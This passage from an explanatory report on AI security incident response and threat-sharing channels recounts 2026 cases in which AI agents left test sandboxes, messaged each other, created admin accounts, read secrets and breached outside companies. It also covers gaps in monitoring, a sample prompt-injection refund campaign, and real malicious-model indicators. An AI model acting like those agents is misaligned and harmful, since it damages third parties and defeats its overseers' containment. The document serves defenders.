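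### Recovery and notification

To recover, the airline removes the malicious document, finds out how it got in, and tests the fix. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases under closer monitoring, so the airline might first allow only small refunds. A review should follow within one to two weeks.

The airline then has to tell the passengers whose data leaked, any regulator the law requires it to notify, and other companies that might face the same attack. It may also need the developer's help, because it cannot repair every part of a hosted model itself, as it could with an ordinary server it owned.

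### How long detection took in 2026

Several AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, so the procedure can be compared with actual responses. "Unclear" marks dates and details that the companies' main reports do not settle.

| Event | First detection | Who detected it | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's production systems, 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own link on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
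| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear |
| Three breaches by Claude models, the earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic | 27 July; one of the three victims still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | August | Anthropic | Unclear | September |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September |

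Five rows are too few to establish a typical delay. They also leave out incidents that nobody has found or reported, so the real delays are probably longer. Most cases arose in the developers' own tests, often with the usual safeguards switched off, rather than from outsiders attacking a customer's deployment. Tests are easier to investigate because the developer can keep complete transcripts without a customer's consent, but they are riskier because a commercial service would have had classifiers that might have blocked the agents.

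In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government heard about the agent 84 days after the event. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which is about the Hugging Face attack, does not mention the Medicare portal.

Outside testers can also notice an incident. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

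### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's report contains the most detailed timeline of any of these cases. The company was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be closed to the internet. The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied their software packages. An internal team noticed the messages and some disallowed internet access around 26 May, during earlier training runs and more than six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face.

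On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network entry points to see which are open. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The package server went down late on 4 July, and another alert followed the next day. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt server online. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again.

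In its response of 5 July, the team isolated the machine, saved the evidence, closed the hole and told the software's maker. That would have been a respectable response for an ordinary server, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company restarted the tests with the same kind of agents. Some of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the message board existed. When a model may be the source of an attack, containment has to include the model as well as the server. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

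The monitoring tools raised alerts before the breach, and people investigated them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these alerts as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, but "missed" is only partly right. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the alerts could have triggered an earlier response. The bigger failures were the decisions to let the test continue in June and to resume it in July, which more sensors would not have corrected. OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

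### Two investigations of one attack

Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face production machine at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised component to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face's detection system, in which a language model sorts security records and looks for connections between them, flagged the intrusion. The company has not said exactly when, but according to Dubach it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Detection within about two days is fast compared with the other cases in the table, but it was too slow to contain an attack that took under 13 hours.

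*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Investigators recovered the actions from logs the agents had left on an outside machine and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. AI models helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days.

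Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe, and did not yet know that its agents were involved.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. By 14:43, agents had begun reading stored secrets, 956 in all, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During the clean-up, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

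The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and contacted the company. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and seen the name of an OpenAI server. From these details, the two companies established that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made this connection nine days after its agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems.

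Wijk and colleagues later estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that, apart from noted exceptions, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their inquiry did not cover how OpenAI had handled its alerts, so the alert times come from OpenAI's own account. The company did, though, hire the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings.

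### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to discover its own breaches. On 23 July, two days after the announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it found all three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident dated from April, so transcripts showing a break-in had existed for about three months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended.

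The cause was a configuration error. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

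One automated defence worked much faster when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity, which makes another overlooked case of that kind less likely, at least in the transcripts it covered.

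Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. Researchers later re-ran the models from selected points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour until there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

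That revision is a reason to treat any company's first explanation as provisional. METR has begun an independent investigation of the four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough inquiry into such cases, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### What the companies changed

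OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If staff met both targets, they would pause a test within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

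OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made the estimate after it knew what the attack looked like. The rule also makes false alarms disruptive, because each unresolved one halts an experiment, and staff might start to dismiss alerts too readily. Reviewers at Anthropic similarly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

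Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It has since deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to leave a test environment. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked external testers to check before every test that the environment is closed, to state which systems the model may access, and to monitor each run continuously.

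Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so slow weekend alerting may have been part of the problem.

Besides improving its alerts, OpenAI required stricter safeguards for all cybersecurity-related work and for work with its newer Astra models. It reported that a significant number of these workloads would stay paused until they met the new standard.

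When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the blocking classifiers reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most.

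## What does a useful warning about an attack on AI contain?

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared two stolen credentials and the name of a server, and worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack. A company includes such traces, called indicators of compromise, in a warning so that the recipients can search their own logs for them.

Most warnings also describe the attacker's method. If intruders send payroll staff a fake invoice with a malicious attachment, the attachment's fingerprint and the address it connects to are indicators, and sending the fake invoice is the method. Software can search for the indicators within minutes. The description of the method helps analysts find the attack after the indicators change.

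Security teams commonly write warnings in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that software can read. A STIX file has separate entries for indicators, malicious programs, attackers and methods, with links between them. Each indicator contains a pattern to look for, such as a file with a certain fingerprint, and the date from which it applies. TAXII, a companion standard, covers delivery. A subscriber's software downloads everything added to a server since its last request and loads the new patterns into the subscriber's detection tools.

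STIX 2.1, which dates from 2021, has standard entries for files, network addresses and emails, but none for a prompt or an agent's tool call. Users can add their own entry types, though these help only recipients whose software recognises them.

### The cost of changing an indicator

Attackers read public warnings too, and an indicator stops working once they change it, so its value depends on how hard it is to change. David Bianco, a security analyst, made this argument in 2013 with his "Pyramid of Pain", which puts file fingerprints at the bottom and attackers' habits at the top. Adding one byte to a file produces a new fingerprint in seconds, and a new network address costs a few dollars, but a group that relies on fake invoices may need weeks to find another way in. Indicators that are easy to change are still useful for searching old logs, which the attacker usually can't alter.

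Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examine which indicators would work for AI. They work for the telecommunications company Orange, and their list of new indicators includes suspicious weights, unusual patterns in datasets and modified training scripts. The first three indicators below carry over from ordinary security, and the others are specific to AI:

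| Indicator | How an attacker escapes it | How a defender matches it |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Saves the file again with a small change | Exact comparison |
| Repository or account name | Registers another | Exact comparison |
| Network address | Rents another server | Exact comparison |
| Injected text | Rewords it, perhaps with a language model | A classifier or a similarity search |
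| Suspicious weight changes | Retrains or compresses the model | Comparison with a trusted original |
| Pattern in a dataset | Chooses another trigger or source | A statistical search of the training data |
| Sequence of tool calls | Finds another route to the same result | A rule applied to the logs |

Injected text is a new kind of indicator in threat intelligence, but attackers can change it as easily as a file's fingerprint. A sequence of tool calls is probably the most durable indicator of an attack on AI, because the attacker often needs those actions to reach their goal.

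Network addresses can be poor evidence even before the attacker changes them. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four that the security company NSFOCUS investigated in connection with malicious models on Hugging Face. Two belong to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea and have no recorded attacks. The latest recorded attacks for the other two date from 2019 and 2022, so blocking all four might mainly inconvenience researchers.

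### What the public collections offer

Krawczyk and colleagues also reviewed the public sources a centre could use to build its warnings. They rate MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable, and consider the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) promising but short of contributors.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' methods against AI systems, modelled on MITRE's widely used catalogue for ordinary networks. It groups these methods by stage of attack, from reconnaissance through access and persistence to damage. Two companies that describe attacks in ATLAS terms can tell when they are describing the same method, even if they share no indicators. Centres can also feed ATLAS directly into their existing threat intelligence systems.

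The AI Incident Database records harm that has already happened. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, including a fatal crash of an autonomous car and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. Its standard fields cover the date, the organisation involved, the system and the people harmed. They don't include indicators, and contributors often leave the optional fields on causes and attackers' intentions empty. The database may be a reliable history of harm, but an analyst could rarely use an entry to search the logs.

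AVID is closer to a list of weaknesses, but it is small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, the latest from 2025. In the example they print, a model rated a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence mentioned. This is a real defect, but knowing about it wouldn't help anyone look for an intruder.

### Matching a modified file

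An ordinary hash matches only identical files, so Krawczyk and colleagues suggest comparing files by similarity to find modified copies. One option is a fuzzy hash such as TLSH, which slides a short window along the file, counts the byte patterns it finds and condenses the counts into a short digest. Changing a few bytes alters few of the counts, so the original and modified files have similar digests. But compressing a model from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers rewrites almost every byte, so it would probably defeat a fuzzy hash.

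Another option is a learned binary code. Software extracts features of the model, such as its architecture, patterns in its weights, or how it splits text into tokens. A neural network then turns these features into a string of bits, having been trained to give similar models similar codes. The number of positions at which two codes differ is their Hamming distance.

Suppose a known malicious model has the code 10110010 and a newly uploaded model has 10010011. The codes differ in the third and eighth positions, so the distance is 2. Whether that counts as a match depends on the threshold. The next table assumes that an attacker's changes flip each bit with 20% probability and unrelated models have random codes.

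| Largest distance that counts as a match | Modified copies missed | Unrelated models matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 36% |

Eight bits are too few for real use. With 64 bits and a threshold of 20, the same assumptions give a miss rate of about 1% and a false match rate of about 0.2%. A platform with a million models would still get roughly 1,800 false matches for each malicious model in the collection.

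The codes of real models also aren't random, because thousands of public models descend from a few popular originals. A poisoned variant of one of these originals will therefore resemble many harmless models. A match suggests a common origin, but an analyst still has to find out whether the new model contains the hidden behaviour.

Krawczyk and colleagues expect similarity matching to detect previously unseen malicious models if they resemble known ones. But they report no test of this on AI models, and they leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future research. For now, a centre can rely on exact matching and should treat similarity scores as leads to investigate.

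### A warning about a malicious model file

Exact matching is enough for a simple warning about a malicious download. The repository, fingerprints and address in this example are real, and Krawczyk and colleagues took them from an investigation by the security company ReversingLabs. The other entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Model files that run an attacker's code when someone loads them |
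| Repository | glockr1/ballr7 on Hugging Face |
| SHA-1 fingerprint, PyTorch file | 1733506c584dd6801accf7f58dc92a4a1285db1f |
| SHA-1 fingerprint, Pickle file | 79601f536b1b351c695507bf37236139f42201b0 |
| Network address | 107.173.7.141 |
| Method | Supply chain compromise through an unsafe file format |
| Who is at risk | Anyone who loaded either file; storing it is not enough |
| What to search | Fingerprints of all stored models; connections to the address in network logs |
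| What to do | Isolate machines that loaded a file and replace every credential stored on them |
| Expiry | None for the fingerprints; review the address after 90 days |
| Circulation | Public |

A recipient can run this search without understanding how the model works. Researchers have constructed two different files with the same fingerprint under the older SHA-1 method, so a new warning should also include a SHA-256 fingerprint. The repository name is the weakest entry after the address. Another malicious repository in the same investigation had a name of mostly zeros, so its owner evidently put little effort into choosing it.

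### A warning about a prompt injection campaign

If attackers hide instructions in documents that customer assistants read, a fingerprint of one document won't match the next version. The invented warning below therefore describes what the assistants do and omits the attackers' text.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Documents from outside cause travel companies' assistants to grant refunds that nobody requested |
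| Who is at risk | Operators whose assistants read outside documents and can issue payments |
| Model and access | Two hosted models, with versions listed, both reached through the developer's programming interface |
| Method | Prompt injection through retrieved documents |
| Behaviour | The assistant reads a document added in the past week, then calls the refund tool without a request from the passenger, and the money goes to an account not used for the booking |
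| What to search | Thirty days of tool-call logs, for all three steps in that order |
| Likely false alarms | Staff correcting a booking through the assistant |
| Variation | Eleven wordings in four languages, with no phrase common to all |
| Evidence | Six cases at two companies; the attack worked in 7 of 20 replays |
| What to do | Quarantine the documents; require human approval for refunds to new accounts |
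| Detector | A signed text classifier, with its miss rate and false-alarm rate |
| Circulation | Behaviour to all members; examples only to teams that are testing a fix |

The rule still works however often the attackers reword the document. To evade it, they would have to change one of the three steps. They could buy tickets themselves and have the refunds paid to the same card, but they would have to spend money first and would leave booking details behind.

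The replay figures help recipients decide how many times to repeat a test before they trust a harmless result. Recipients also need to know the likely false alarms, because a recipient with a different refund process may need to adjust the rule.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

Warnings about ordinary software often cite a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each software flaw one number, so that a vendor and its customers know they mean the same flaw. Various organisations assign the numbers, each within its stated scope, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. A number does not indicate how urgent a flaw is, as speakers stressed at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026).

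Many AI flaws don't fit this system. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether a CVE number for that particular model would help users find and fix the problem. NVIDIA argues that the answer to both is almost always no, because jailbreaks, model extraction and leaks of training data affect models as a class. It would instead give numbers to flaws in the software that loads or serves a model. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting guidance on AI also emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in models.

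A prompt injection can therefore qualify if it exploits a particular product. For example, CVE-2024-3303 is a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives the affected versions, the oldest of which is 16.0, so an administrator can check whether the installed version is affected and update it. By November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 numbered flaws under this type of weakness.

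A jailbreak that works on several hosted models is different, because customers have no version to look up and no update to install. A model file with a planted backdoor is an intermediate case. NVIDIA concedes that such a file may deserve a number, since it is a specific object with reproducible behaviour.

NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them off a public list of flaws. Its claim that a jailbroken model is working as designed also conflicts with McGregor's view that such a model has failed as a secured system. NVIDIA's practical argument is stronger, because numbering every jailbreak would rarely help customers decide what to do.

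### One report for several recipients

Flaws that don't fit CVE still need to reach the people who can fix them. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI oversight relied on periodic audits and had no structured way to report problems that users found after release. Carnegie Mellon University decided in 2023 to set up its AI response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. By 2024 the university's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) was handling AI flaws within its existing process for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately before anyone publishes it.

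*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44% didn't mention AI in their policies, and 39% either dismissed such reports or had no way to receive them.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that they collected very different information. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS had 53. Developers told them that a useful report names the model, its version, and how and where the user accessed it, but of these details, most forms collected only the model's name. Only two systems recorded whether the flaw was already public, although recipients considered this critical for setting priorities.

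Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The report is in JSON-LD, a structured format that software can interpret. The reporter can download it or send it to selected developers, databases and government agencies.

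The question about abuse material comes early because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. If the reporter answers yes, FLARE-AI directs them to the appropriate authorities and does not forward the report.

A FLARE-AI report goes mainly to people who can investigate or fix a flaw, so someone still has to turn it into a warning for those at risk. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one way to do this. Reports can go to CERT/CC, whose staff check whether other products share the flaw, coordinate with their makers and, where appropriate, issue a CVE number and a public note. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

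### Warning without teaching the attack

A detailed warning can also serve as instructions for an attack. With ordinary software, the danger falls as users install the fix. A prompt injection may remain useful to attackers for longer, because no patch ends this type of attack, though developers can make models more resistant to it. The same text may also work on other companies' models.

Even short public records can contain a lot of information. One entry from November 2026 in CIRCL's list gives the product, its affected versions, where an attacker enters the text, and the gist of the instruction.

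Leaving out the details also has a drawback, because defenders cannot test a fix for an attack they cannot reproduce. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that disclosures about machine learning should include working attacks more often, because published attacks tend to ignore practical obstacles, such as getting access to the system, and defenders cannot easily judge the real danger. At the CVE Program's forum, speakers for open-source projects likewise asked for tests and for proof that a reported flaw is real.

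Including an example attack in a warning adds less danger if similar examples are already public. Krawczyk and colleagues list an open dataset of 602,000 prompt injection attempts, so another generic example would hardly help an attacker, but an example of a new attack on a named product would.

The usual compromise is to restrict who receives a warning. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme maintained by FIRST, the sender marks a warning red for named individuals only; amber for the recipients' organisations and, where necessary, their clients; green for a wider community; or clear for everyone. The sender can also split a warning, as in the second specimen, by describing the behaviour widely but sending the examples only to a few testers. A leak becomes more likely as the group grows. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract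 attackers. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, although recipients presumably keep the ones they receive.

Instead of sharing examples, the sender can train a small text classifier on the attacks it has collected and share only this detector. Recipients run it on the documents their assistants retrieve. The classifier has to work on text because recipients run different models. Its training examples need reliable labels. The security company HiddenLayer recommends a labelled set of 5,000 examples but advises against an unlabelled set of 602,000.

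An attacker who obtains the detector can reword an attack until its score drops. The sender could limit the number of attempts by keeping the detector on its own server, but recipients would then have to send their documents to the sender. Before running a shared detector, recipients should check its signature and scan it for malicious code, because it is a model file. They should first run it without letting it block anything, because the stated false-alarm rate may not hold for their own traffic.

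## Through which bodies do companies and governments share warnings about AI attacks?

No single organisation distributes warnings about attacks on AI, so a company with a warning to share must decide where to send it. The main American channels accept different kinds of information, and two of them may not have opened yet.

| Channel | Who belongs | What they send | Who analyses it, and what comes back | Status |
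|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) | Companies, US agencies, foreign governments | Incidents and weaknesses in AI systems | The US agency CISA; alerts and help with coordination | Procedure published in January 2025, present use unclear |
| Industry ISACs, such as Health-ISAC | Organisations in one industry | Traces and methods of attacks | The ISAC's analysts; alerts to members | Operating |
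| AI-ISAC | Probably AI companies and essential services | Threats to AI and flaws in models | Undecided | Ordered in July 2025, apparently not open |
| Carnegie Mellon's AI response team | Anyone can report | Flaws in AI products | University staff; contact with the makers, public notes | Operating |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Mainly the members; reports from other members | Agreement signed in 2025 |
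| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Organisations across the AI industry | Incidents and near misses | Joint reviews; tests, detection rules and guidance | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, essential services, US agencies | Software flaws that AI has found | Government and industry engineers; prioritised fixes | Operating since summer 2026 |

### The 2025 playbook

Companies and governments can voluntarily share warnings about attacks on AI through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership run by the US government's civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which sets out how partners can report these attacks and what CISA may do with the reports.

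CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which about 150 participants from government and industry talked through invented incidents. At the first, held at a Microsoft site in Virginia, participants explored how AI incidents differ from ordinary ones. At the second, in the San Francisco offices of the data company Scale AI, they tested a draft of the playbook on a simulated attack in the financial sector. Such exercises are good at exposing confusion over who should call whom, but they can't test whether a company would hand over embarrassing records after a real attack.

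The playbook's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, another system that it enables or creates, or information stored on either. An airline assistant that leaks bookings after a prompt injection qualifies. Some near misses also qualify, because the definition includes imminent danger.

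The definition fits less well when the AI is the attacker. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a factory's ordinary server, the damaged system is neither an AI system nor one that an AI system created. The factory could report an ordinary intrusion. The developer would have the most informative records of what happened, but it might conclude that it had no AI incident to report.

One of the playbook's checklists covers what partners can share routinely, such as suspicious activity and trends. Another covers a particular incident or weakness, including how somebody detected it, which systems it affects and what the defenders have done. The playbook's worked case is the fake PyTorch component of December 2022. With the facts that PyTorch's developers published at the time, a report on it would look roughly like this:

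| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened? | An attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, and installers chose it over PyTorch's own component of the same name |
| Who is at risk? | Anyone who installed the preview version of PyTorch on Linux with the pip tool between 25 and 30 December |
| What did it do? | It sent out details of the machine and files from the user's home directory, including login keys |
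| What should users do? | Uninstall PyTorch and torchtriton, then install a newer preview version |
| What prevents a repeat? | PyTorch renamed the component and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI |

A recipient could act on this report within minutes, because it contains an exact package name and exact dates. But the attacker exploited ordinary software distribution, which response teams have handled for decades. So the case is a weak test of whether the checklists suit attacks on a model's behaviour, where a report may have to describe a sequence of actions that works only some of the time.

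The sender labels each report under the Traffic Light Protocol and can ask CISA to forward it without the sender's name. Anonymity helps a large bank more than a small company, because a description of an unusual product may identify its maker anyway. Anonymity also slows follow-up questions, because a recipient who wants to know which model version was involved has to ask through CISA.

When CISA receives a report, its analysts check it and combine it with what they already know. They may then notify other victims, circulate ways to detect the attack, work with the affected system's maker on a fix, or call partners together if the attack is serious. All of this is at CISA's discretion, so a company that sends a report cannot count on any particular response.

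It is unclear whether CISA still follows the playbook. The procedure needs analysts and people who know the companies, but the agency has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to a figure cited at a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026 and reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Axios's *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites a source who said employees no longer seemed empowered to work with industry as they once had. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency published a strategy in October with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities. The playbook might survive that review, but a company should probably confirm that somebody is reading the reports before it relies on this channel.

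### The government's AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. It assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department; and the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. That matters because a hospital and a bank may use the same model but belong to different ISACs.

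AI companies would probably use an AI-ISAC to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses in every sector. This information might cover flaws in AI models, but also phishing and malware that attackers produce with AI. The last two are attacks that use AI, so even a working AI-ISAC might spend much of its time on work other than protecting AI systems.

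On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described the proposed AI information-sharing center as a "pre-decisional memo" still circulating within the government. He knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the memo contained several options and that officials had not decided how to split leadership between government and industry.

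Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating existing private groups, and he wanted industry to be satisfied enough with the AI-ISAC that it wouldn't later set up a parallel group. But a private body had already taken the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. A company therefore needs to check which AI-ISAC it is dealing with before sending anything confidential, because joining the private body does not connect the company to the government's planned centre.

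The government's project has made no visible progress since February. In March, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the centre as something the Action Plan called for. In early July, the newest item in the news site CyberScoop's AI-ISAC collection was a report on Andersen's February remarks, though a gap in one site's coverage proves little. The White House would have had good reason to mention a new centre when it set out its cybersecurity work on 25 November, but EdexLive's report on that statement, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, covers several programmes and does not mention an AI-ISAC.

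One of the three responsible offices also has no permanent leader. Trump removed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director in November, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as permanent director. The White House also plans to make the office part of a reorganised cybersecurity structure, which could easily delay the memo further.

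### University and industry channels

Anyone can report a flaw in an AI product to Carnegie Mellon's AI response team through CERT/CC, without being a member. In April 2025 CERT/CC published note VU#667211 on two jailbreaks that worked against assistants from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Jailbreaks like these fit the CVE system poorly, but CERT/CC could still tell every developer about them at once.

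The team is limited because it works mainly on flaws. Coordinated disclosure is private at first, so if criminals are already exploiting a flaw to attack hospitals, somebody also has to warn the hospitals.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, gives competitors a faster way to warn each other. Its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about flaws that could compromise a model, threats such as unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one developer finds a network of accounts extracting its model, the others can look for the same payment cards or prompts.

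Outsiders cannot easily judge how much information the members exchange. The agreement leaves out companies that build products on these models. An airline that builds on a developer's model, for example, learns of a warning only if the developer passes it on, and the developer can protect its own service without telling the airline.

SAFE is meant to include more organisations. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-led group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed it on 4 August 2026 and invited outsiders to help write the rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft provides for confidential reports, prompt notice to affected organisations, and joint reviews of everything from the model to the people operating it. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings.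 It would cover open and proprietary systems.

SAFE would accept near misses as well as incidents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probed a boundary and failed. OpenAI's experience supports him. Its staff knew about the agents' message board by late June. If OpenAI had shared this, other developers could have checked their own test environments, and Anthropic might have found its misconfigured one before late July. This assumes that OpenAI would have reported an event its staff didn't consider serious enough to stop the test.

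Krell also argues that existing disclosure doesn't suit agents, because there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have had. That is only partly true. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw that the maker of the package server's software could repair, but no software update would fix the agents' willingness to exploit it.

Under the draft, the governing body would represent the whole industry, and no single vendor could control the findings. That safeguard matters because NVIDIA sells the chips that most of these systems run on and publishes its own models. The proposal will also need staff, money and a rule for when a public warning must override confidentiality.

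### Gold Eagle handles a different problem

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, requiring a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, the group of AI developers and essential services mentioned earlier. Gold Eagle exists mainly to protect ordinary software from AI-assisted attackers, although its description uses the words "AI cybersecurity".

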